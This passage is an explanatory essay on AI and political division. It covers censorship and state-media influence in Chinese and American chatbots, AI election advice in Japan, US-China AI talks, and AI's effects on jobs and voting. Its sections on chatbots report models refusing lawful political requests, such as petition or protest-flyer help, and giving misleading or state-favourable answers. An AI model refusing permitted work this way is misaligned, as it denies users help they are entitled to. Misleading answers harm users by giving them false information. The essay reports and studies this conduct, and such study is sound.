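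Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused less than 3 per cent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such an answer may mislead more than a refusal, because someone who gets a refusal at least knows something is missing.

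Seven of those nine models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The last column of the table applies the overlap formula to their results, counting each response as a refusal or not.

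| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models refused | Four American models refused | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% | 0.37 |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.76 |
| Invented country | 28.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |

The Chinese models mainly restricted help with politics in China. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and referred the user to official channels. The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (60 per cent against 33), even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found that China's social media censors similarly left much criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective than those censors and also refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise a government without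 organising anyone.

These requests were in English. In Chinese, the models refused less often, but evasive replies rose from 2 to 23 per cent of political answers, so counting only refusals would make the models look more open in Chinese than they are. The sample of companies is also small. On a separate set of harmful requests, the Chinese models seemed to single out politics more than the American ones did, but about a quarter of the possible splits of the eight models into two groups of four would give a difference at least as large.

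### Training data, later training and filters

Developers train a model on a vast amount of text, then train it further to shape its answers, and they may add filters when they deploy it. Any of these stages could produce a political slant.

Much of DeepSeek's censorship seems to come from later training. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censors and put them to V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 refused only about 13 per cent. Choosing prompts that R1 refused exaggerates the difference between the models somewhat, but the difference is too large for that to be the only cause. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this reasoning often mentioned sensitive facts missing from the final answer. Filters then block more. *Six misconceptions about large language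 models* (2026) reports that independent groups have retrained or edited R1 so that it answers political questions, with little loss of ability.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after later training. They asked the models which side had acted more justifiably in disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and then swapped the countries' roles. Before that training, Alibaba's Qwen showed no clear preference for or against China. Afterwards, the average odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and telling the model to be as neutral as possible reduced this preference but did not remove it. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from their maker's country, though only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Six out of seven could easily happen by chance, so Qwen's shift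 is much better evidence than the general pattern.

Training text still matters, including for American models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a widely used training collection shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. After they trained one of Meta's models further on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect.

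Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. According to Osmonbekov's *Multi-part case study on China's media* (2026), the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. A figure of 50 per cent would mean that language made no difference. A comparison of 37 countries found that, in those with less press freedom, models also tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty between Chinese and English.

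These findings are compatible, because state media in the training text can tilt how any model describes China, while later training and filters mostly determine what Chinese models refuse to discuss. In Pan and Xu's results, refusal rates changed much less when the language was switched than when an American model was swapped for a Chinese one. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least often among the Chinese models. This suggests that regulation matters, but Pan and Xu note that their study cannot prove it, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

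Chatbots can answer the same political question differently in different languages, so divisions in political information need not follow national borders. A person in California who asks an American chatbot about the Chinese government in Chinese may get a more favourable account than a neighbour who asks in English.

### More than two groups of models

The widest comparison of models by country, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), does not show two blocs. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models in up to six languages to describe 3,991 political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean and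 Russian leaders more favourably.

The models differed most along a dimension running from progressive and pluralist to conservative and nationalist, which accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in ratings. A second dimension, with criticism of China at one end, accounted for 11 per cent. Models from Arab countries stood furthest from the rest. Grok and Google's Gemini differed on many of the issues that divide Americans, and Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's, which seems aimed at foreign customers. Buyl and colleagues collected these answers in late 2024, so the positions of particular models may have changed since.

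Models from rival countries also share some tendencies. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models rate policies randomly attributed to the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini gave the same policy a lower score when it was attributed to China or Russia. DeepSeek mostly did not, except when asked for a short justification.

American models can apply other countries' speech restrictions. Osmonbekov describes a test that Meta's Oversight Board ran from Australia on ten models from six companies. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism when the requests concerned countries that restrict speech, and 14 per cent when they concerned freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled every one about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none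 of the requests, so companies can avoid the problem.

### Chinese models abroad

Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, or learned settings, and many people outside China now build on these open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025 and led by 1.15 billion to 723 million in March 2026. By February 2026, developers based 70 per cent of new modified models on Chinese ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in AI research papers that used a single model family.

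Usage figures support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), a report in a Chinese state-run newspaper, gives totals from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. In one week of October 2026, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and American models 19 trillion. These add up to only 61 per cent of the reported total of 172 trillion, so the national figures look incomplete. OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who use the ChatGPT app. Download counts include repeat downloads, such as those by a program that downloads the same model every night.

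Developers use Chinese models largely to write code and build products, where Chinese politics rarely comes up, but it can appear unexpectedly. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Restrictions in a model's weights remain in every copy unless someone removes them, but filters on a company's own service are not copied with the model. The spread of Chinese models is therefore good evidence that the technology has not split into two closed systems, but it provides little evidence about what foreigners think of China.

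### American models in a Japanese election

Foreign-built AI models can give a skewed picture of a country's politics without anyone intending it. In the last week before Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026, Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party 36,300 fictional voters should support. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that all five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although other parties held broadly similar positions on the issues tested.

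A general left-wing bias does not explain this. When the profiles contained no policy views, three of the five models usually recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party. Adding policy views changed the choice of party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender and region changed it by at most 7.

Hall and Miyazaki attribute the result to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party puts its newspaper, *Akahata*, online for free, while Japan's main news organisations block AI companies' software from their sites to protect their copyright. The party's pages were among the models' most-cited sources, and the models treated them as ordinary journalism. Letting a model search X moved its recommendations further left, though an American might expect the opposite from Musk's platform.

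The experiment used invented voters, so it does not show that anyone changed their vote. The pattern is also better established than the explanation, which relies on the sources the models cited. If the explanation is right, a Japanese company's model would probably make the same mistake with the same search results. Japan could do more to prevent the mistake by giving models access to independent news, or by publishing the parties' positions in a standard format, as Hall and Miyazaki suggest, than by building a national model.

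### What governments ask of models

The United States regulates the political content of AI models far more lightly than China does. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as its main example of ideology. Companies that do not sell to the government can ignore the order, whereas China's rules bind every company that offers a chatbot to the public there.

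The order could still influence the models everyone else uses, because a company may prefer to tune one model for all its customers. Buyl and colleagues doubt that any law can define neutrality, and warn that governments could abuse a neutrality requirement to restrict speech. They would prefer that companies disclose the choices that shape a model's politics, and that no small group of models dominate.

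Other governments support "sovereign AI", meaning models that their own country controls and that suit its languages and laws. Germany funded Teuken, whose designers wanted it to reflect European values, and it did differ from most other models in Buyl's comparison. But many national models are adapted from foreign ones. The makers of Silma, a Saudi model, adapted Google's Gemma, and Singapore's national programme based a 2025 version of its Sea-Lion model on Qwen. Silma was still at the opposite end of Buyl's main dimension from Google's own Gemini, which suggests that adapting a foreign model, even at low cost, can change its politics a great deal. Sovereign AI therefore seems more likely to produce many national variants than two blocs.

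### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September 2026, around the time of Xi's state visit to the United States, while Beijing was also courting other countries with open-weight models. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

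The United States and China made almost identical commitments but gave the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

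The American and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and tariff cuts covering roughly $60 billion. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American government said that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

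Chatham House, a British think tank, considers binding agreements on AI politically impossible for now. China cannot accept inspections that would expose its companies' models, and the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty. The 2026 agreements required neither inspections nor limits on industry, so they are consistent with that view. They are still useful because a channel for communicating about incidents could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did not set up their hotline until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war.

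### How far the "AI cold war" comparison holds

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a 2018 article in *Wired*. Supporters of the narrative point out that AI has military as well as civilian uses, that the American and Chinese armed forces are investing in it, and that America restricts chip exports to China. Critics answer that Americans have exaggerated a rival's technology before, as with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, and that technology companies use the supposed threat to argue against regulation.

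As in the original stalemate, two powers are far ahead of everyone else, now the United States and China in AI, and each treats the other's progress as a danger. Some of the critics' evidence is now weaker. They cited a count of 61 notable American models to 15 Chinese ones, but Chinese companies now make the most widely used open-weight models.

The American and Chinese economies, however, are far less separate than the American and Soviet economies were. American trade in goods with the Soviet Union came to about $4.5 billion in 1979, a good year for that trade, or less than $20 billion in 2024 prices. Trade in goods with China came to about $582 billion in 2024. Tariffs and export controls have made the United States and China less dependent on each other, but the summits of 2026 were largely about how to keep trading.

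China is not offering the world an ideology as the Soviet Union did. Its models restrict politics mainly when it concerns China, which would be of little use to a government trying to convert other countries. Liu and colleagues' results closely fit the purpose of the 2023 rules, which protect the Communist Party's position at home. Some American writers still see AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy, and Chinese state media can lead foreign chatbots to portray China more favorably.

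AI is bipolar in only one of the two senses Wayman distinguishes. Power over AI is concentrated in two states, but other countries have not formed two tight groups around them. Singapore can use American chatbots and still build its national model on a Chinese one. Chatham House describes "Pax Silica", an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, as resting on shared economic interests rather than common values, which gives members less political reason to avoid Chinese models.

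Chatham House also argues that nations increasingly live in incompatible information environments. That is partly true of China and the West, but China's censorship is much older than its chatbots. The same caveat applies to the Chinese territory in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. No study has yet measured whether Chinese chatbots have moved their users' opinions further from those of people abroad. China and the West would be much more likely to become two separate publics if the United States and its allies banned Chinese models as firmly as China blocks ChatGPT.

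## 2023–2026: AI as a threat to jobs and as a political issue

AI could also divide people within a country by changing who can earn a good living. Chinese imports and industrial robots did this in factory towns, where they mostly helped conservatives and the radical right. AI threatens different workers. The Kiel Institute's *Who is Afraid of AI?* (2026) lists data analysts, software developers and translators among the workers most exposed to AI, and construction labourers and nursing aides among the least exposed. A job is exposed if AI can do or help with many of its tasks, so exposure can mean either replacement or higher productivity.

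Workers highly exposed to AI are more often graduates, who tend to live in cities and hold liberal views on cultural questions. A party that blames immigrants for lost jobs may therefore appeal to them less than it did to factory workers. Job losses would also be less visible. A furniture factory's closure hurts the whole town and gives its voters a shared grievance, but no single place suffers as badly when a hundred city firms each hire two fewer trainees. American cities mostly elect Democrats by wide margins, so even a large swing among young graduates might change few seats.

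The reaction to AI could still be larger than the reaction to robots. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that earlier machines took over physical tasks and left people free to move into work that required intelligence. AI competes for that work too, so the people it displaces may have no better job to move to. Carvalho describes a worst case, and nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026.

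### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll records of several million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses in these records. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

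Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. From its 2022 level, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

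Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim this proves that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed when the estimate was 16 per cent. However, the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less convincing alternative explanation. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

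Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. In a separate bank bulletin, Genre and Parpais write that more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, and that the main effect so far was higher productivity. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, so AI cannot explain all of Canada's decline.

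AI has probably made it harder for young people to start some office careers, but it has not yet caused a shock like the one Chinese imports caused in American factory towns. Any political effects up to 2026 must therefore come largely from what people expect AI to do.

### What people expect AI to do to work

According to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), 62 per cent of French people think AI puts jobs at risk, although the French Treasury itself considers the net effect uncertain. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, a press release on a study of 38 European countries, reports that the prevailing view in most of them is that AI destroys more jobs than it creates.

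*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) used a survey of 37,079 people. Those who thought AI replaced jobs were less satisfied with democracy. To test whether the belief was a cause, the researchers showed about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States a scenario in which AI either replaced or created jobs. People who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in political decisions about AI than those who read about job creation. However, the job-creation scenario may have raised trust as much as the replacement scenario lowered it. The experiments also tested only a single message, while voters hear many conflicting ones.

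Government payments may not replace everything people lose when they lose their jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while the rest cared more about its purpose, the company of other people or their status. One worker in five would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary to leave it.

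Workers who mainly valued pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects overall. But among workers who valued other things, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose more steeply with the expectation that AI would harm their own industry. This may help explain why people who lost out to imports and robots often voted on immigration instead of benefits. The finding is only a correlation, and generally gloomy people may expect the worst from both AI and politics. Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in the subject, supported the survey and is one of Jacobs's two affiliations.

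### How exposed workers vote

Very few studies have linked AI to votes or party preferences, and their findings conflict. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, using the shift-share method from research on Chinese imports. Its measure was the number of job advertisements mentioning AI relative to the number of unemployed people. In counties where this measure rose by one standard deviation more, the Democrats' vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points more. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning places and 2 in Democratic strongholds.

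Antoniades and colleagues suggest that AI jobs improved the local economy, so moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House, and that the jobs also attracted graduates, who lean Democratic. If the first explanation is right, the result is little evidence of a shift between left and right, because the same boom under a Republican president should help Republicans. The size of the effect is also suspicious, because one extra AI vacancy per thousand (about one standard deviation) seems far too small an increase to move more than 3 per cent of the vote. AI vacancies may simply have appeared in places that were doing well for other reasons. The study also measures only the jobs that AI creates, not the ones it threatens.

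In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, Inglese (2025) used a British panel survey from 2017 to 2024 to compare graduates and students whose fields of study led to jobs more exposed to AI with those whose fields led to less exposed jobs, before and after ChatGPT's release. On two of three measures of exposure, those with one standard deviation more exposure became more supportive of redistribution, but by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and only one of the two results was statistically significant. One measure also showed a gain of about one percentage point for Labour, but none showed a gain for Reform UK, the main party of the British radical right.

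Knotz's *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* found that graduates who thought a robot, software or AI would probably replace them within five years were about 3 percentage points more likely to support a populist or radical-right party than other graduates with similar incomes, industries and backgrounds. Among people without degrees, this belief made no significant difference. The data come from 27 countries in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. About a third of people expected to be replaced, and graduates worried about as much as everyone else.

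Two European studies of occupations contradict each other. According to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people in occupations exposed to AI in Western Europe are less likely to support the left or the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* associates exposure with more support for the radical right in 26 European countries, using surveys that ended before ChatGPT was released. The studies cover different countries and may measure different things, since the second rates exposure by comparing job tasks with patents, which could also pick up older kinds of automation.

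Workers exposed to AI also do not necessarily fear it. The Western European study attributes its result to the tendency of workers in exposed jobs to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. If so, they have little reason to want more redistribution. Their politics could change quickly if those hopes proved wrong, but the direction is unclear. Inglese's results point slightly to the left and Knotz's to the right. None of these studies shows that fear of AI has decided an election.

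### Left and right in 33 parliaments

Politicians have begun to take sides before most voters have. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026 and found 5,317 about AI and work. They used an AI model to classify each speech by whether the speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and by what the speaker proposed to do. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human coders.

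The parties differed along familiar left-right lines. About nine in ten speeches by the radical left described AI as a threat, and fewer than a third mentioned an opportunity. Among speeches by conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 per cent mentioned an opportunity and about a third mentioned a threat. Greens leaned towards seeing a threat, while social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. The figures cover only speeches that expressed a clear view, and one speech could count as both.

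Radical-right parties have not presented themselves as defenders of workers against AI, even though the spread of robots helped them win votes. They talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do, in terms of national strength and the danger of falling behind. They may be able to benefit from economic anxiety without mentioning technology, as they did when factory workers blamed immigrants.

Speakers rarely proposed compensating people who lose their jobs. Income support, shorter working hours and similar measures made up 2.3 per cent of the responses they proposed, compared with 55.2 per cent for investment and adoption and 21.8 per cent for regulation and restriction. Training made up most of the rest. The debate so far is therefore about how fast AI should spread and under what rules, rather than who should pay for the damage.

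AI and work was still a minor subject in early 2026, when fewer than one speech in a hundred was about it. Parties in government were more positive than those in opposition, so some apparent ideological differences could change after an election. Averages for each party family also hide internal disagreements. Social democrats look moderate partly because they include one group that worries about workers and another that wants faster modernisation.

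### Splits inside both American parties

In the United States, the divisions within the parties are easier to see. In May 2026, the political scientist Kyle Saunders argued in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* that AI splits both parties internally, at nearly a right angle to the divide between them. The table gives some of his examples.

| Party | More hostile to AI or its companies | More favourable to AI |
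|---|---|---|
| Democrats and allies | Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, large trade unions | Gavin Newsom, Ritchie Torres, the investor Reid Hoffman |
| Republicans and allies | Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Steve Bannon | JD Vance, David Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen |

The groups in each column agree on little. Sanders wants to protect jobs, while others on the left mainly want to break up large companies. Blackburn is mainly concerned about child safety. Saunders accepts that the two hostile wings sound alike but want different policies, and that the map describes politicians, donors and campaigners rather than voters. A list of names also can't show how large each wing is.

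Votes and bills in Congress give some support to both views. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Blackburn turned against the ban. That November, Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed making companies report job losses caused by AI. But the most restrictive proposals have come from the left. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the building of AI data centres. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and its sponsors' views do not reliably indicate those of the whole Democratic Party.

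Campaign money from the AI industry doesn't follow party lines closely either. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future with more than $100 million, and the group set up separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours more regulation and also backs candidates from both parties. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored an AI safety law. Saunders puts Bores on the pro-AI side, which shows how hard it is to classify people who want AI to develop under stricter rules as either for or against AI. Elon Musk's roughly $300 million for Donald Trump in 2024 was much more partisan, but Musk had many reasons besides AI.

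### Will AI deepen the existing divide?

The LessWrong forecast of a conflict over AI assumes that its winners and losers already belong to opposite political camps, at least in the United States. It predicts that professionals, office workers and students, who lean left, will lose their jobs to AI or find their degrees worthless. They will form unions, strike and protest, and will demand a basic income, strict regulation and jobs reserved for humans. Business owners, who lean right, will support AI because it saves them wages. Manual workers will support it too, because they will keep their jobs and get cheap medical and legal advice. Conservatives will also use it to replace civil servants. AI would then become part of the conflict between left and right and make it much worse, perhaps even violent.

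The forecast assumes that AI advances gradually enough for politics to respond. It also assumes that the two parties' supporters face clearly different risks and notice the difference, but so far neither is true. *The Politics of AI* uses Gallup surveys of American workers, in which 57 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans had a degree. Many Republicans also work in offices, however, and the difference in exposure was small. On an index where a higher score means that AI could affect more of a job's tasks, Democrats averaged 0.459 and Republicans 0.433 at the end of 2025.

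Democrats and Republicans were even closer in their fears about their own jobs. Among Democrats, 14.1 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years, compared with 13.1 per cent of Republicans, which gives an overlap of 0.99 between the parties' answers. The figures exclude people who have only ever called themselves independents, but this is unlikely to hide a large gap between the parties. A Pew survey in June 2025 found similar agreement on a broader question, with 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

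An earlier survey contradicts the forecast more directly. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2023 survey that asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what would happen if a company adopted AI, and groups them by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 37.5 per cent, thought companies would profit while workers and customers lost out. Another 33.5 per cent thought AI would make workers better at their jobs. The rest expected little change or didn't know.

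The pessimists were more likely to be rural, white and middle-aged, and the optimists to be urban, young and university-educated. In the United States, the pessimists were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Biden. This is almost the reverse of the forecast, in which educated city-dwellers fear AI and Trump's supporters welcome it. In Canada, the pessimists were more likely to have voted for the New Democratic Party, which has close ties to trade unions. Pessimism was therefore associated with the right in one country and the left in the other, so it does not seem to be inherently right-wing or left-wing.

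People's policy demands were just as hard to classify as left or right. Pessimists were more likely than optimists to want AI taxed and regulated, usually a left-wing demand, and to want less immigration, usually a right-wing one. Optimists preferred education and retraining. These are only associations. The votes were cast two or three years before the survey and before ChatGPT was released, so beliefs about ChatGPT cannot have caused them. The survey also took place before it was clear that hiring of young graduates had fallen, and their optimism may not have lasted.

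The forecast better matches what politicians want to do about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that in 2022 and 2023, Republican officials were less likely than other officials to support retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, taxes on companies' use of robots, and AI regulation in general. That fits the pattern in the 33 parliaments. But parties would probably disagree about taxes and regulation no matter whose jobs AI threatened, so this is not evidence that voters' jobs are causing the split.

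The argument that AI divides each party from within fits the polls better, though not conclusively. A cross-cutting issue would produce similar levels of worry in both parties, but so would an issue that few people have thought about, and Saunders notes that voters rank AI well below inflation, immigration and health care. The two parties' supporters may also worry for different reasons, such as corporate power in one party and their children in the other.

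Saunders also does not expect the split inside each party to be permanent. He thinks voters with firm views on technology will gradually move to the party whose leaders share them. If so, AI could still become a partisan issue, but through this sorting of voters rather than the economic interests in the LessWrong forecast. The parliamentary speeches suggest that the left would most likely favor restriction and the right growth, but Republicans like Hawley would first have to lose the argument inside their party.

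### Less hostility but more camps

It matters a good deal whether AI becomes a party issue. Suppose a country has two equal parties that disagree completely about taxes, and each voter also wants AI either restricted or left alone. Each combination of views on taxes and AI counts as a camp. The table applies the formulas for overlap and for the effective number of parties to three versions of this country.

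| Share who want AI restricted, party A and party B | Overlap on AI | Effective number of camps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.80 | 3.8 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |

In the first row, AI is another issue that divides the two parties, as in the LessWrong forecast. In the last row, every voter agrees about AI with half of the other party and disagrees with half of their own. The country has more camps, but each has possible allies in both parties. Agreeing with opponents and disagreeing with allies may both reduce hostility, as they did briefly in the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues.

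The effect would probably last only if people kept meeting such opponents and allies and cared about AI nearly as much as they care about taxes. A voter who thinks the other party is destroying the country will not like that party much more because they agree about data centres. Cross-cutting issues can also be bitter, as race was in 1960s America.

What happens to the extra camps depends on the electoral system. American elections make it very hard for a third party to win seats, so the camps would mostly compete inside the two existing parties, in primaries and for campaign money. Under proportional representation, they could become separate parties, or voters could move between existing ones. Social democratic parties look most at risk of this because they contain both views of AI, while their rivals on either side hold only one.
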